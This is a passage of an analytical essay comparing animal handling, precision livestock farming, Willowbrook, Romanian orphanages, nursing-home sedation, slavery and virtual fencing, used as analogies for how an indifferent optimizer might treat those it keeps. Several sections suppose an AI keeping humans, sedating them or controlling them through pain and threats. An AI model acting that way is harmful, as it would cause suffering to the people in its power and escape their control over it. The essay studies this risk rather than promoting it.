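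Even an owner who knows about the problem may find it hard to correct, because handling is a habit that workers repeat many times a day, often without thinking. In Hemsworth's figures, 77% of untrained dairy workers' physical contacts with cows were negative, and training reduced this only to 47%. Wilhelmsson and colleagues had to address drivers' wish to conform with their co-workers and their mistaken belief that they had no time to be gentle. Rough handling can slow loading, because frightened pigs freeze or crowd together.

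The workers also seldom share in the profit. If gentle handling adds 10 minutes to each of two daily milkings on a 100-cow farm, the extra labour costs EUR 200 a month at EUR 20 an hour. If each cow gives 29 litres more, as in the 94-farm trial, and milk sells for EUR 0.40 a litre, the farm earns an extra EUR 1,160. A worker on a fixed wage receives none of this and, unless the owner pays for the extra time, works 20 unpaid minutes a day. Grandin advises against paying handlers by the number of animals they move, because it rewards them for hurrying.

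Sometimes the loss falls on another business. When cattle pass from a ranch through an auction and a dealer to a feedlot, nobody along the way has to pay for the bruises that rough handling leaves on the meat. Some truckers are paid by the kilogram, so they earn more by overloading their trucks. After one slaughterhouse began to charge $25 for each pig that arrived unable to walk, Grandin saw far fewer such pigs there, and the managers didn't need to change anyone's feelings about pigs to get this result.

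Finally, each stockperson on a modern farm looks after more animals than before. Acharya and colleagues note that workers have less time for friendly contact, so a larger share of their contact with the animals consists of restraining, injecting or operating on them. The owner may not be making a mistake here, because hiring another worker to calm the cows could cost more than the extra milk is worth.

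### Where a better optimizer would stop

A more competent keeper would avoid many of these losses, for example by measuring fear, rewarding gentle workers, and charging whoever caused a bruise. It would not have to make the workers fond of the animals. *A multimedia-based cognitive-behavioural intervention programme improves the attitude of stockpeople* describes a trial in which training improved workers' attitudes to handling pigs but did not change their general attitudes towards pigs.

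Rough handling therefore probably does more harm on human farms than it would under a capable indifferent optimizer. But such an optimizer would reduce fear only as long as doing so raised output, and several experiments suggest that this would leave a good deal of distress. In the 1987 experiment, the pleasantly handled pigs came to people much sooner than the control pigs but grew no faster, so a keeper interested only in growth would have no reason to provide the friendlier treatment. Acharya and colleagues also cite studies in which pleasant daily contact with pregnant sows did not increase the number of piglets born alive or weaned.

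Veal calves are a clearer case of suffering that need not slow growth. In an experiment that Hemsworth cites, 36% of the calves given ordinary handling had ulcers, compared with none of those given extra gentle contact. Both groups grew at about the same rate, so an owner paid by weight would gain nothing from preventing the ulcers. But the gently handled calves had larger energy reserves in their muscles, which affect meat quality, so an owner paid for quality might still gain from gentle handling.

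Short periods of fear can also leave output unchanged. Acharya and colleagues describe an experiment in which young sows received rough handling every day for the eight days before they were due to come into heat. Each session raised their cortisol for at least three to four hours, but they became pregnant as often as other sows and had as many embryos. It takes considerable stress to suppress reproduction. A keeper that wanted only piglets would therefore have reason to prevent months of fear, but not a week of it.

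Handling also depends heavily on what the animal is worth. Grandin observes that people often treat old breeding animals and newborn male dairy calves badly because they are worth little. The calves became more valuable as more American farmers raised them for beef, and she argues that raising an animal's value often improves its welfare. An indifferent optimizer would follow this pattern more consistently, handling a cow carefully while she gave plenty of milk and much less carefully when she was sent to slaughter.

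The optimizer might also replace stockpeople with machines, which can't get angry at the animals. Zulkifli warns that automation can increase animals' fear of people, because animals that seldom meet people don't get used to them. People would then frighten the animals less often but more severely, for instance when catching them for transport.

### What automated monitoring detects

Farms have begun to use cameras, microphones and other sensors to monitor animals continuously, a practice called precision livestock farming. It could reveal many of the losses that managers now miss. *Smart Animal Welfare*, a review from August 2026, predicts that it will reduce disease, improve efficiency and let farmers intervene earlier.

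Berckmans (2026), in *Precision livestock farming*, describes an animal as turning the energy in its feed into meat, milk, eggs, fibre or offspring. Sensors can measure each part of this process, and Berckmans regards welfare as very important to its efficiency. An indifferent optimizer could accept this reason for monitoring animals, since a cow's fear would matter to it if the fear diverted energy from milk.

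Researchers are also building systems to measure welfare more broadly. *Integrating physiological indicators and Precision Livestock Farming to support European animal welfare*, a 2026 systematic review, compared 100 studies of monitoring technology with the signs that the European Commission proposes for judging welfare on farms: death and illness, antimicrobial use, lameness, injuries, abnormal behaviour, crowding, and relations between animals and people.

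An indifferent owner would want early warning of death, sickness and lameness in his animals, because these cost him money. But he may crowd animals on purpose to raise the shed's total yield, and a sensor that measures crowding precisely could help him find the most profitable number. Abnormal behaviour such as pacing may cost him nothing, so he might switch off that alarm or never buy it.

Sensors can pick up some effects of better housing that farmers would probably miss. *Environmental enrichment reduces displacements and reorganises circadian patterns*, a 2026 study of dairy calves, tracked where the calves were and when they fed. It found that enrichment changed their daily rhythms and reduced how often they displaced one another. The researchers suggest that farms could use such tracking to detect changes in welfare automatically, but caution that nobody has yet established how well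 these measurements reflect what a calf feels. They also call for studies of whether the changes affect health and production. If production doesn't improve, an indifferent owner will have no reason to provide the enrichment, even if sensors detect its effects.

The same recordings could be more useful to a buyer or an inspector who cares about the animals. In *Livestock-handling assessments to improve the welfare of cattle, pigs and sheep*, a 2018 review, Grandin writes that "people manage the things that they measure". Her example is the slaughter industry, where handling and stunning greatly improved after major meat buyers began to score them. The plants had always been able to count how often workers used a goad or an animal fell, but they did much more to reduce these numbers once buyers checked them.

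## Neglect and sedation of people in institutions

An institution usually loses nothing by leaving its residents frightened or lonely, because it doesn't sell anything they make, whereas a farmer may get less milk from a frightened cow. Whoever pays for the institution can easily check whether the residents are alive, what they cost and how much trouble they cause, but how they feel is much harder to check. Disabled people at Willowbrook in New York, abandoned babies in Romania and people with dementia in nursing homes have all depended on institutions of this kind.

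### Willowbrook State School

Willowbrook, on Staten Island, housed children and adults with intellectual disabilities. According to *Forty Years After The Willowbrook Consent Decree* (2015), by the National Council on Disability, a federal agency, it had room for 4,000 people but held over 6,200 in 1969, more than any other state-run institution of its kind in the United States.

Much of the evidence about conditions there comes from a lawsuit that residents' parents and civil liberties lawyers brought in 1972. The judge, Orrin Judd, heard five days of testimony, visited the buildings, and reported his findings in *New York St. Ass'n for Retard. Child., Inc. v. Rockefeller* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 1973). By the end of 1972 the population had fallen to 4,727. Over three-quarters of the residents had an IQ below 35, about a third had epileptic seizures, and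 more than half had lived there for over 20 years.

Professional standards from 1964 called for one attendant for every five such residents on the first shift and one for every seven on the second. In Willowbrook's dayrooms, one attendant was often responsible for 15 or more. Divided equally among 15 people, an attendant's time came to four minutes an hour for each, including those who couldn't eat, wash or use a toilet without help.

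There were more than 1,300 reported injuries, assaults and fights in eight months of 1972, about five a day. Parents testified that their children had lost teeth and an eye, and that another resident had bitten off part of a child's ear. Every set of toilets had at least one that didn't work. Judd called the conditions hazardous to the residents' "health, safety, and sanity".

None of this required anyone to wish the residents harm. For almost a year, a hiring freeze that began in December 1970 kept Willowbrook from replacing attendants who left, and its salaries were too low to attract enough professionals. Nearly 40% of the attendants left each year. Injuries such as broken teeth were by-product suffering, since the state saved money on wages but gained nothing from the injuries themselves. Bad conditions didn't drive residents away either, because courts had committed most of them and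 the families of the others had nowhere else to send them.

Officials had known about the problem for years, as legislative reports had described overcrowding and too few staff since 1964. According to Disability Justice's *Willowbrook*, Senator Robert Kennedy made an unannounced visit in 1965, found thousands of people living in dirt and rags, and said their rooms were less comfortable than cages in a zoo. The state drew up a five-year plan and made minor changes, but conditions soon became as bad as before.

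The 1972 exposure had a more lasting effect. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group that took part in the lawsuit, credits a reporter and a photographer from the *Staten Island Advance* with publicizing the conditions first. The television reporter Geraldo Rivera then filmed inside, and millions saw his footage of children lying in their own faeces. The parents sued that March.

Judd's 1973 ruling set a low minimum standard. He rejected the argument that residents had a constitutional right to treatment, but found that they had a right to protection from harm, which entitled them to living conditions at least as good as those of prisoners. He ordered the state to hire more staff, make repairs and stop secluding residents.

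A settlement two years later went much further. Judd (1975) approved this consent judgment and described 29 pages of standards covering 23 areas, from staffing to therapy. The standards were based on the view that residents could grow physically, intellectually and emotionally, and would lose abilities without active help. The state agreed to reduce Willowbrook to 250 beds or fewer within six years, and a review panel was to monitor its progress. According to the later ruling in *New York State Ass'n for Retarded Children v. Carey*, most residents would move to community homes with no more than 10 or 15 beds.

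The state missed its target. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Nysarc & Parisi v. Carey* reports that in 1982 another judge found that the state had violated the agreement and ordered the appointment of a special master to monitor it. The ACLU recalls that it took years of litigation to make officials improve conditions and provide the money. Like the rules on docking pigs' tails, the agreement achieved little until someone could enforce it. Willowbrook closed in 1987. A permanent injunction from 1993 still protects its former residents, and the NYCLU expects monitoring to continue until the last of them dies.

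### The Bucharest Early Intervention Project

Willowbrook's residents had disabilities before they arrived, so it is hard to tell how much of their later condition the institution caused. A randomized trial in Romania deals with this problem. Its subjects were babies whose parents had abandoned them at or soon after birth and who lived in six institutions in Bucharest.

The institutions gave the children food and shelter but had too few caregivers, who lacked the training and resources to stimulate them. *The Moderating Effects of Sex on Consequences of Childhood Maltreatment* reports that the children suffered severe deprivation but relatively little threat. According to *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care*, staff in many institutions for young children follow a rigid schedule, leave children alone for long periods and hardly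 engage with them.

The researchers assigned children in institutions at random either to move to foster families or to continue receiving the usual care. Without random assignment, comparing children who left with those who stayed would be misleading, because families may choose the healthiest ones. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* describes how they screened 187 children, excluded 51 with serious medical conditions, and drew slips of paper from a hat to divide the other 136 into two equal groups. Foster care barely existed in Bucharest at the time, so the researchers worked with Romanian officials to build a network of 56 foster families. Social workers encouraged the foster parents to commit emotionally to the child. The children were just under two years old on average when they moved.

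The trial ended when the children were four and a half, but the researchers went on testing them. The table shows the average difference that assignment to foster care made between the ages of two and a half and 18, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference in the foster care group |
|---|---|
| IQ | 0.39 higher |
| Height, weight and head size | 0.28 higher |
| Brain activity (alpha power) | 0.06 higher, not significant |
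| Signs of reactive attachment disorder | 0.61 lower |
| Signs of disinhibited social engagement disorder | 0.35 lower |
| Anxiety, depression and similar problems | 0.22 lower |
| Aggression and rule-breaking | 0.15 lower, not significant |
| Signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | 0.05 lower, not significant |

The largest difference was in attachment. A child with reactive attachment disorder seldom looks for comfort when upset and barely responds when someone offers it. A child with disinhibited social engagement disorder is overly familiar with strangers and may wander off with one. Staff could easily overlook reactive attachment disorder, because a child who has stopped asking for comfort makes less work for them.

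These figures probably understate the harm of growing up in an institution, because the trial mostly compared children who left early with children who left later. Child protection authorities gradually moved children in the usual-care group to families too, and by age 18 all but 13 of them had left institutional care.

The benefits lasted. Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022) report in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* that, at 18, the foster care group had IQs nine points higher than the other group. Better caregiving and more secure attachment explained part of the gain. Aggression and rule-breaking hardly differed between the groups in early childhood, but by adolescence the foster care group had fewer such problems. Wade, Fox and colleagues (2018) found in *Effect of Foster Care Intervention on Trajectories of General and Specific Psychopathology*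 that mental health also developed better in the foster care group between the ages of 8 and 16. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that this group was less irritable at 16.

Foster care did not improve every outcome. Mens, Jopling and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, examined the participants at about age 22. They had expected the foster care group to have a lower risk of heart disease and diabetes, but its members had a higher body mass index and larger waists than those who had stayed in institutions. Judging care by waist size alone might therefore have favored the institutions. Earlier studies had linked rapid catch-up growth after deprivation to such risks.

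Caregivers reported most of the psychiatric symptoms, and a foster parent may describe a child more favourably than an employee would. That can't explain the differences in IQ and growth. A larger uncertainty is that nobody directly measured how the babies felt from day to day. Unlike a low IQ, anxiety and depression are usually forms of suffering, and the trial found less of both in the children who left early. But it doesn't establish whether the children who stayed had lives that were bad on balance.

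How long the deprivation lasts seems to matter a great deal. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events*, a 2025 study of Romanian children adopted in Britain, notes that those who had spent less than six months in institutions were largely unaffected, while longer stays were associated with markedly worse outcomes at every age. The effects were not always permanent. In *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, a 2026 study of the same group, children who had received psychological therapy or special educational support tended to improve more, even after the researchers accounted for the length of their deprivation.

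Natural selection plausibly explains why food and shelter weren't enough. For most of human history, a baby without a devoted adult soon died, so babies evolved to seek one and to protest when nobody came. Babies still have this need in an institution that keeps them alive without such an adult, just as a caged mouse still has the urge to explore.

### Sedation in nursing homes

An institution can also reduce protest with drugs. Chemical restraint means giving someone a drug to make them easier to manage, not to treat an illness. The Willowbrook parents asked the court to end the practice. *Welsch v. Likins Consent Decree* (1977) settled a similar lawsuit over a state hospital in Minnesota and includes a part on "major tranquilizers", an older name for antipsychotics. These drugs treat the delusions and hallucinations of illnesses such as schizophrenia, but they also make people drowsy and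 slow.

Today the practice is best documented in nursing homes. People with dementia may shout, wander at night or fight the person who is trying to wash them, and responding patiently takes time. Human Rights Watch (2018) estimated in *"They Want Docile"* that in an average week American nursing homes gave antipsychotics to over 179,000 people who had no diagnosis the drugs were approved to treat. Its researchers visited 109 homes, mostly ones with above-average use, so their interviews describe the worse part of the industry. Many residents and relatives told them that nobody had asked for meaningful consent. The US Food and Drug Administration has warned since 2005 that the drugs increase the risk of death in older people with dementia.

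The federal government began a campaign in 2012 to reduce antipsychotic use and published each home's rate. The national rate fell from about 24% of long-stay residents to about 15% over the following decade. But the measure left out residents with schizophrenia and two other conditions, and didn't count other sedating drugs.

A home could therefore improve its score without reducing sedation. For example, a home where 25 of 100 residents take antipsychotics has a rate of 25%. If doctors record schizophrenia for 10 of those 25, the measure excludes them, and the rate becomes 15 out of 90, or 17%. If doctors then switch five of the other 15 to an anticonvulsant, an epilepsy drug that can also sedate, the rate falls to 10 out of 90, or 11%, even though all 25 are still taking drugs that can sedate them.

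The US health department's inspector general reported signs of both changes in *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2022). Between 2011 and 2019, the share of Medicare's long-stay residents who received antipsychotics fell from 31% to 22%, while the share who received anticonvulsants rose from 28% to 40%. The share who received any psychotropic drug, meaning one that acts on the mind, stayed at about 80%. From 2015 to 2019, the number of residents whom homes reported as having schizophrenia, but who had no such diagnosis in their medical claims, nearly tripled. Schizophrenia rarely begins in old age. Some anticonvulsant prescriptions were surely for epilepsy or pain, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the decline was real.

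Officials have since tried to close these gaps. In 2023 they began to audit diagnoses of schizophrenia. Under guidance that took effect in April 2025, inspectors were to treat unnecessary psychotropic drugs together with chemical restraints. In June 2025 the government announced that it would also count prescriptions that appear in insurance claims but not in the homes' own reports, which had evidently understated antipsychotic use. It estimated that this would raise the national antipsychotic rate from just under 15% to about 17%.

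A 2024 regulation would have required a minimum number of nursing hours per resident, but Congress postponed its enforcement in 2025 and the government repealed it that December. The inspector general had found higher use of psychotropic drugs in homes with fewer registered nurses per resident. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with homes using drugs in place of staff.

Australia's Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety called its 2019 interim report *Neglect* and listed an over-reliance on chemical restraint among three problems that needed urgent action. Its final report in 2021 recommended that the government subsidize a new course of antipsychotics for a nursing home resident only if a psychiatrist or geriatrician had started it.

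### Whether sedation relieves distress or hides it

A sedated resident may suffer less. Someone with dementia who believes that intruders are in the room is probably terrified, and an antipsychotic that removes the delusion removes the terror too. Deep sleep would also spare a person hours of distress. If drugs usually worked like this, an indifferent keeper could use sedation to bring bad lives closer to neutral cheaply.

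People with advanced dementia often can't describe how they feel, so staff judge distress by behaviour, counting shouts, blows and attempts to leave. A drug can lower these counts by calming a resident, or by leaving her too stiff or drowsy to move while she is still in pain. Some antipsychotics can cause akathisia, an inner restlessness that patients who can talk describe as very unpleasant. Veterinarians face the same problem with azaperone, which makes a piglet easier to handle without relieving its pain.

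Treating a likely cause of the distress with a drug that doesn't sedate can help separate the two possibilities. *Efficacy of treating pain to reduce behavioural disturbances in residents of nursing homes with dementia* (Husebo, Ballard and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial with 352 agitated residents of 18 Norwegian nursing homes. The researchers randomly assigned units of the homes to a systematic programme of pain relief or to usual care. Most of the treated residents received only paracetamol. After eight weeks, agitation had fallen by about 17% compared with usual care. The trial had no placebo, but paracetamol doesn't make people drowsy, so the likely explanation is that some residents had been agitated because they were in pain. An antipsychotic might have quietened them equally well without relieving the pain.

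Evidence from withdrawing the drugs is less favourable to this view. In a trial in 16 British care homes, Ballard and colleagues (2017) found that reviewing prescriptions roughly halved antipsychotic use, but was associated with worse quality of life when the homes added nothing else. Extra social interaction offset the harm. The drugs may have been relieving real distress, or residents may have become more aware of how dull and lonely the homes were.

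The effect of sedation on suffering depends on the drug, the dose and the cause of the distress. An institution judged by how quiet its residents are has no reason to find out whether a drug has relieved their distress. If one drug removes fear and another removes only movement, and both cost the same and quiet people equally well, the institution has no reason to prefer either. The same would be true of an AI that sedated the people it kept.

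Distress normally alerts a keeper to a problem and gives the keeper a reason to act. A resident who shouts disturbs others, upsets visitors and may prompt an inspection, so even a manager who doesn't care about her has some reason to find out what is wrong. Once a cheap drug can stop the shouting, that reason largely disappears, much as tail docking leaves a pig farmer with less reason to improve the pen.

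### Burdens, sources of income and good institutions

Unlike laying hens or people in forced labour, most of these residents were not kept for what they produced. A Willowbrook resident was chiefly an expense to the state of New York. This weakens the comparison with an indifferent optimizer, because Willowbrook had no output that would fall when a resident lost an eye. An optimizer that needed its people to think or work might look after them considerably better, but it might also work them hard, which Willowbrook had little reason to do.

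The contrast is only partial. According to Disability Justice, overcrowding at Willowbrook helped hepatitis spread, and medical researchers took advantage of this to deliberately infect residents in vaccine studies without their consent. In their lawsuit, parents also complained that residents worked without pay. A commercial nursing home earns money for each day a resident occupies a bed, so it has a financial reason to keep her alive, though not necessarily to keep her happy. This is closer to instrumental use, although families who visit can move her elsewhere.

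These institutions also had a legal duty of care, and many of their staff cared about the residents. William Bronston, a physician at Willowbrook, publicly called it a "human warehouse". So, like factory farms, the institutions are examples of weak concern rather than indifference.

Nearly every improvement began with someone who cared about the residents and had some power over the institution. Parents sued New York, journalists embarrassed it and judges could punish it. In Romania, officials and researchers arranged foster families for institutionalized children. A keeper that answered to nobody would face no such pressure.

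Institutions can still treat people well. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*, a review of earlier research, includes a small study of a well-run children's institution in which 47% of the children were securely attached to a caregiver. Children were more often secure if their caregivers responded sensitively and if they had stayed longer. Two studies of foster care found rates of 52% and 69%, while another small study of institutions found no securely attached children. The samples are too small for precise comparisons, but the range suggests that the quality of care matters as well as the type of placement.

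Some nursing homes have also cut sedation without replacing one drug with another. In a programme across 150 Australian homes, Westbury and colleagues (2018) trained staff, showed each home how its prescribing compared with that of other homes, and had pharmacists, nurses and doctors review residents' drugs. Over six months, antipsychotic use fell by 13% and the use of benzodiazepines, another kind of sedative, fell by 21%, with no significant rise in the use of sedating antidepressants.

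Better care may save money overall. Ballard and colleagues (2018) tested a programme in 69 British nursing homes. It trained staff to plan care around each resident and gave residents with dementia about an hour of extra social interaction a week. Agitation fell and quality of life rose, both modestly, and total health and social care costs were lower than with usual care. But a home that pays for the training does not receive all the savings, because some go to whoever pays for doctors and hospitals.

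## Slavery, goads and electric collars as uses of pain for control

Castrating a piglet causes by-product suffering and whipping a slave causes coercive suffering, and the two respond to different remedies. An indifferent farmer gives up castration as soon as a painless alternative costs less, as some British farmers did by slaughtering pigs young. A slaveholder would refuse even a free drug that numbed his workers to the whip, and would pay to keep it away from them. He gives up the whip only when another method is more profitable. Suppose whipping adds 30 units of output and costs 10 in overseers' wages, injuries and runaways, for a net gain of 20. A system of rewards that adds 20 units and costs 5 has a net gain of only 15, so the owner keeps whipping. If escape becomes easier and the cost of whipping rises to 20, its net gain falls to 10 and he switches to rewards.

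Employers can also use force to make people accept work. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2009) argues that force or the threat of it was central to most labour transactions throughout much of history. In its model, an employer spends money on "guns", which make refusing the job worse for the worker. The employer coerces less when the worker has better alternatives elsewhere, because getting that worker to work hard then costs more.

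Under slavery, suffering that was a by-product of work is hard to separate from suffering inflicted to force people to work. A field hand's exhaustion didn't benefit the owner, but she would not have worked until she was exhausted without the whip.

### Fenoaltea's model of forced labour

Some owners drove their slaves with the whip, while others paid them, trusted them with money and eventually freed them. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, explains the difference by the kind of work. Every task takes both effort and care, but digging a ditch takes mostly effort and pruning a vine mostly care. An owner can motivate workers with supervision and pain, or with rewards such as money, privileges and the prospect of freedom.

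Pain works best for controlling workers when the job depends mostly on effort, because an overseer can see at once who is digging slowly. Carelessness is harder to see, since a badly pruned vine may look healthy until the next harvest, and by then the owner may not know who pruned it.

Fear also changes how well people work. Fenoaltea cites psychological research which found that anxiety and anger raise arousal, a state of bodily alertness. High arousal helps with heavy physical work but hinders work that requires thought. He also cites a foreman at the Watertown Arsenal, an American weapons factory that introduced "scientific management" before the First World War. The workers there were free and were not whipped, but the foreman complained that the more often managers punished them for mistakes, the more terrified the men became of misreading the drawings.

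Finally, pain makes workers hostile, and they may break tools, injure animals or damage crops. The damage they can do depends on what they can reach. Fenoaltea estimates that an American slave in 1860 worked with about $600 of land, buildings, livestock and equipment. Roughly $200 of this, a quarter of the price of an average slave, was vulnerable to carelessness or malice. In a Roman vineyard, planting one iugerum (about a quarter of a hectare) cost about as much as an ordinary slave, and one slave could tend five iugera, so he could ruin vines worth about five times his own price.

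An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of incentive depends on the task. Suppose output is

Q = e^a × c^(1−a)

where e is effort, c is care, and a, between 0 and 1, is how much the task depends on effort. Pain produces an effort of 10 and a care of 2, while rewards produce 6 of each. Supervision and whips cost 1 unit of output, and rewards cost 1.5.

| Task | a | Net output with pain | Net output with rewards |
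|---|---|---|---|
| Digging | 0.9 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Pruning | 0.3 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

An owner who cares only about output uses pain to get workers to dig and rewards to get them to prune, and switches between the two when a is about 0.63. He gives no weight to their suffering, so his milder treatment of the pruners is not evidence of kindness.

### Field gangs, miners and household slaves

The model fits many patterns historians have found. In the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the rock face were free. Ironworks in Maryland and Virginia more often gave slaves incentive payments, while mines relied more on the whip. Slave miners in the Chocó region of Colombia won their freedom unusually often, which also fits the model because they separated precious metal from loose deposits, and that work takes more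 care than strength.

Vines and olives on Roman estates needed careful work. The agricultural writer Columella advised against using chain gangs, wanted an overseer who could manage men without cruelty, and recommended admitting slaves to the infirmary even if they were pretending to be ill. Planting a vineyard also required deep digging, and pain would have been effective in driving that work. Fenoaltea suggests that owners may have found it more profitable to hire outside gangs for the digging, because driving their own slaves with pain would have lost them the slaves' goodwill.

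Attempts to treat workers better also had different results in different kinds of work. Robert Owen forbade the beating of children in his British cotton mills and still made high profits, largely because his workers cooperated willingly. A missionary society tried to turn the Codrington sugar plantations in Barbados into model estates based on mutual affection, but drivers there were still using whips in the fields in 1827. This contrast is what the model predicts, though two cases can't establish the rule, and sugar planters had other reasons to resist reform.

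Household slaves cooked, nursed children and handled valuables, and their owners couldn't easily watch them constantly. Owners often rewarded loyal service with freedom. In *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire*, Temin (2001) argues that the frequent freeing of Roman slaves gave them a reason to cooperate with their owners, and that this made Roman slavery very different from slavery in the Americas.

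American owners freed about 0.06% of slaves a year in the 1850s. One estimate for Rome between 81 and 49 BC is that owners freed 16,000 a year out of three or four million slaves, or about 0.4% to 0.5%. The historian P. A. Brunt dismissed such calculations as worthless, and Fenoaltea trusts remarks by Roman writers more, such as Cicero's reference to six years as the normal term of captivity. But Cicero moved among rich households, where slaves were probably freed more often than in the mines.

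Households and fields also differed in who worked there, which weakens the comparison between them. Captors tended to put women and children in the house and send men to heavy labour, partly because they considered the men dangerous. American owners also beat and raped household slaves, although housework requires care. An owner could indulge his anger or desire even when this made the slave's work worse, which an indifferent optimizer would not do.

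Rewards did not remove the threat of pain. Some American owners rented disobedient slaves to mines as punishment. A cook who worked for privileges might therefore have worked partly out of fear of losing her place, even if nobody ever struck her.

### Whipping and the growth of cotton picking

Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode studied the records of 142 plantations in the American South in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (2008). They found that the average amount of cotton each picker gathered per day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862, or 2.3% a year. Historians disagree about how much of the increase came from violence. Olmstead and Rhode mainly credited new varieties of cotton, which pickers could gather faster.

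Edward Baptist offered a different explanation in *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014). He argued that planters set each picker a quota, weighed the cotton every evening, whipped those who fell short and raised the quota once people learned to meet it. On this view, torture forced enslaved people to keep inventing faster ways of picking.

Testimony from enslaved people supports part of this account. Solomon Northup, a free man whom kidnappers sold into slavery, wrote in *Twelve Years a Slave* (1853) that a new hand was whipped to make him pick cotton as fast as he could on his first day, and the weight he picked became his daily minimum. But picking required nimble fingers as well as effort, and Northup still picked badly after repeated whippings, so his owner eventually gave him other work.

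Olmstead and Rhode replied in *Cotton, Slavery, and the New History of Capitalism* (2018) that Baptist had misread the evidence and neglected plant breeding, though they did not deny the brutality. The amount a worker picked each day also rose and fell over the season as the bolls ripened, which is hard to reconcile with a quota that only went up.

The disagreement is about what caused the growth in daily picking, and whipping could have raised output a great deal without causing any of that growth. Suppose that in 1801 a picker gathered 40 pounds a day under threat of whipping and would have gathered 32 without it. If new seed quadrupled both amounts, they would become 160 and 128. The seed would explain all of the growth, but the threat would still account for a fifth of the cotton in each year. Whipping could explain the growth only if it had become much more effective over time. New varieties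 better explain most of the fourfold increase, because they spread during those decades and made each pound easier to pick.

A fall in output after emancipation in 1865 can't show how much whipping had added to output per hour, because freed families worked shorter hours and many women and children left the fields.

### Electric goads

Drivers and slaughterhouse workers use electric goads, battery-powered rods that give a shock on contact, to make animals walk forward. Like the whip, the goad works only because the animal feels pain.

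A goad fails when the animal can't do what the worker wants. If a pig is stuck behind another pig, a shock can't move it, and repeated shocks raise its heart rate and may leave it too exhausted to walk. EU slaughter rules therefore allow workers to use goads only on adult cattle and pigs that refuse to move when they have room ahead. Workers may shock only the hindquarter muscles, for no more than a second at a time, and must stop if the animal doesn't respond.

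Temple Grandin, whose scoring system helped companies that buy from slaughterhouses reduce the use of goads, also changed the buildings. Cattle often stop because of a shadow, a reflection or a slippery floor. Once the plant fixes the problem, most of them walk on without a shock, and the goad no longer saves the workers any time. Fear from careless handling, unlike shocks used to move stopped cattle, usually gains the farm nothing.

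### Virtual fencing

A virtual fence replaces wire with a collar that tracks the animal by satellite. The farmer draws a boundary on a phone or computer. When a cow reaches it, the collar plays a sound, then shocks her if she keeps going. If she turns back, the sound stops and she gets no shock. On collars made by the Norwegian company Nofence, the tone rises in pitch as the cow continues. If she ignores several warnings and shocks, the collar stops shocking her and alerts the farmer that she has escaped.

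Dana Campbell and colleagues tested how quickly cattle learn this in *Tech-Savvy Beef Cattle?* (2017). They put collars on six heifers and moved the boundary several times over 22 days. The heifers learned the first boundary within about 48 hours and then stayed on the permitted side at least 96.7% of the time. They increasingly turned back at the sound alone, even at new boundaries, so they had learned what the sound meant, not just where to avoid.

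In a larger trial in 2019, Campbell and colleagues compared virtual fences with ordinary electric tape in 64 steers over four weeks. Stress hormones in the animals' dung did not differ between the groups. The virtually fenced steers spent slightly less time lying down, a difference of under 20 minutes a day. About 70% of the cues needed only the sound, and the rest ended in a shock. Dina Hamidi and colleagues (2022) also found no sign of greater stress when they compared virtual and physical fences for young cattle in *Heifers Don't Care*.

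These trials compare the collar with electric tape, which also gives a painful shock. They show that the collar is probably no worse than the tape, but cattle may still mind both. Dung samples could also miss a brief fright, and an average can hide one animal that gets far more shocks than the rest.

The number of shocks depends on how often an animal approaches the boundary and how often it ignores the sound. A cow that approaches ten times a day and ignores half the sounds gets five shocks a day. If she later approaches four times a day and ignores one sound in twenty, she gets one shock every five days. She still stays inside the boundary because of the shocks she got at first.

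Farms are adopting electric collars because they save wire and labour. In June 2025 investors valued Halter, a New Zealand company that makes them, at one billion US dollars. Farmers can use Halter's collars to keep cows in and to guide them to fresh pasture or to milking. Guiding cows this way gives a keeper more occasions to threaten them, though it may also reduce shouting and chasing.

### When a threat needs little pain

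Whipping was far from rare under American slavery, although Fenoaltea notes that slaves could ordinarily avoid punishment by working fast enough. The index to John Blassingame's collection of slave testimony has 125 page references under "brutality" and "whipping". If the threat of punishment had worked completely, slaveholders who punished only slow workers would have had no reason to whip anyone.

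Caroline Lee, Ian Colditz and Dana Campbell (2018) argue in *A Framework to Assess the Impact of New Animal Management Technologies on Welfare* that for a shock to do little harm, the animal must be able to predict it and control whether it happens. A good virtual fence meets both conditions because a sound always comes before the shock and turning back always prevents it.

Around 1970, Jay Weiss tested how warning and control affect rats given electric shocks. When two rats received identical shocks to the tail, the one that heard a warning tone before each shock developed far fewer stomach ulcers than the one that heard tones at random. In another experiment, one rat could prevent or stop the shocks by turning a wheel, and a second rat that received the same shocks without any control developed more ulcers. When Weiss then gave rats a brief shock each time they made the correct response,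 they became sicker than helpless rats, so responding correctly protected a rat only when it reliably ended the shocks.

An animal can't predict the shock if it is new to the collar, can't hear the tone, or meets a boundary that has shifted because of a positioning error. It can't avoid the shock if other cattle push it across. A cow may also understand the tone and cross anyway because her calf or the only good grass is on the other side. A keeper can respond by increasing the shock, but moving the boundary would prevent more pain.

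Human overseers also inflict pain for other reasons. An overseer may misjudge who is slow, or whip one person to frighten the others. If he raises the quota whenever people meet it, working harder protects them only until the next increase, and some will eventually be unable to meet it. An optimizer with better information would make fewer mistakes, but it would still set a quota that some people miss if the extra output from the others was worth more than what it lost by punishing those who missed it.

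The threat of punishment can make people miserable even if it is never carried out, so counting shocks or lashes leaves out the dread of those who always obey. A cow that has learned where the boundary is may graze calmly for days, but a mother who knows that an owner might sell her children can't avoid the danger and forget about it.

### Threats between powerful agents

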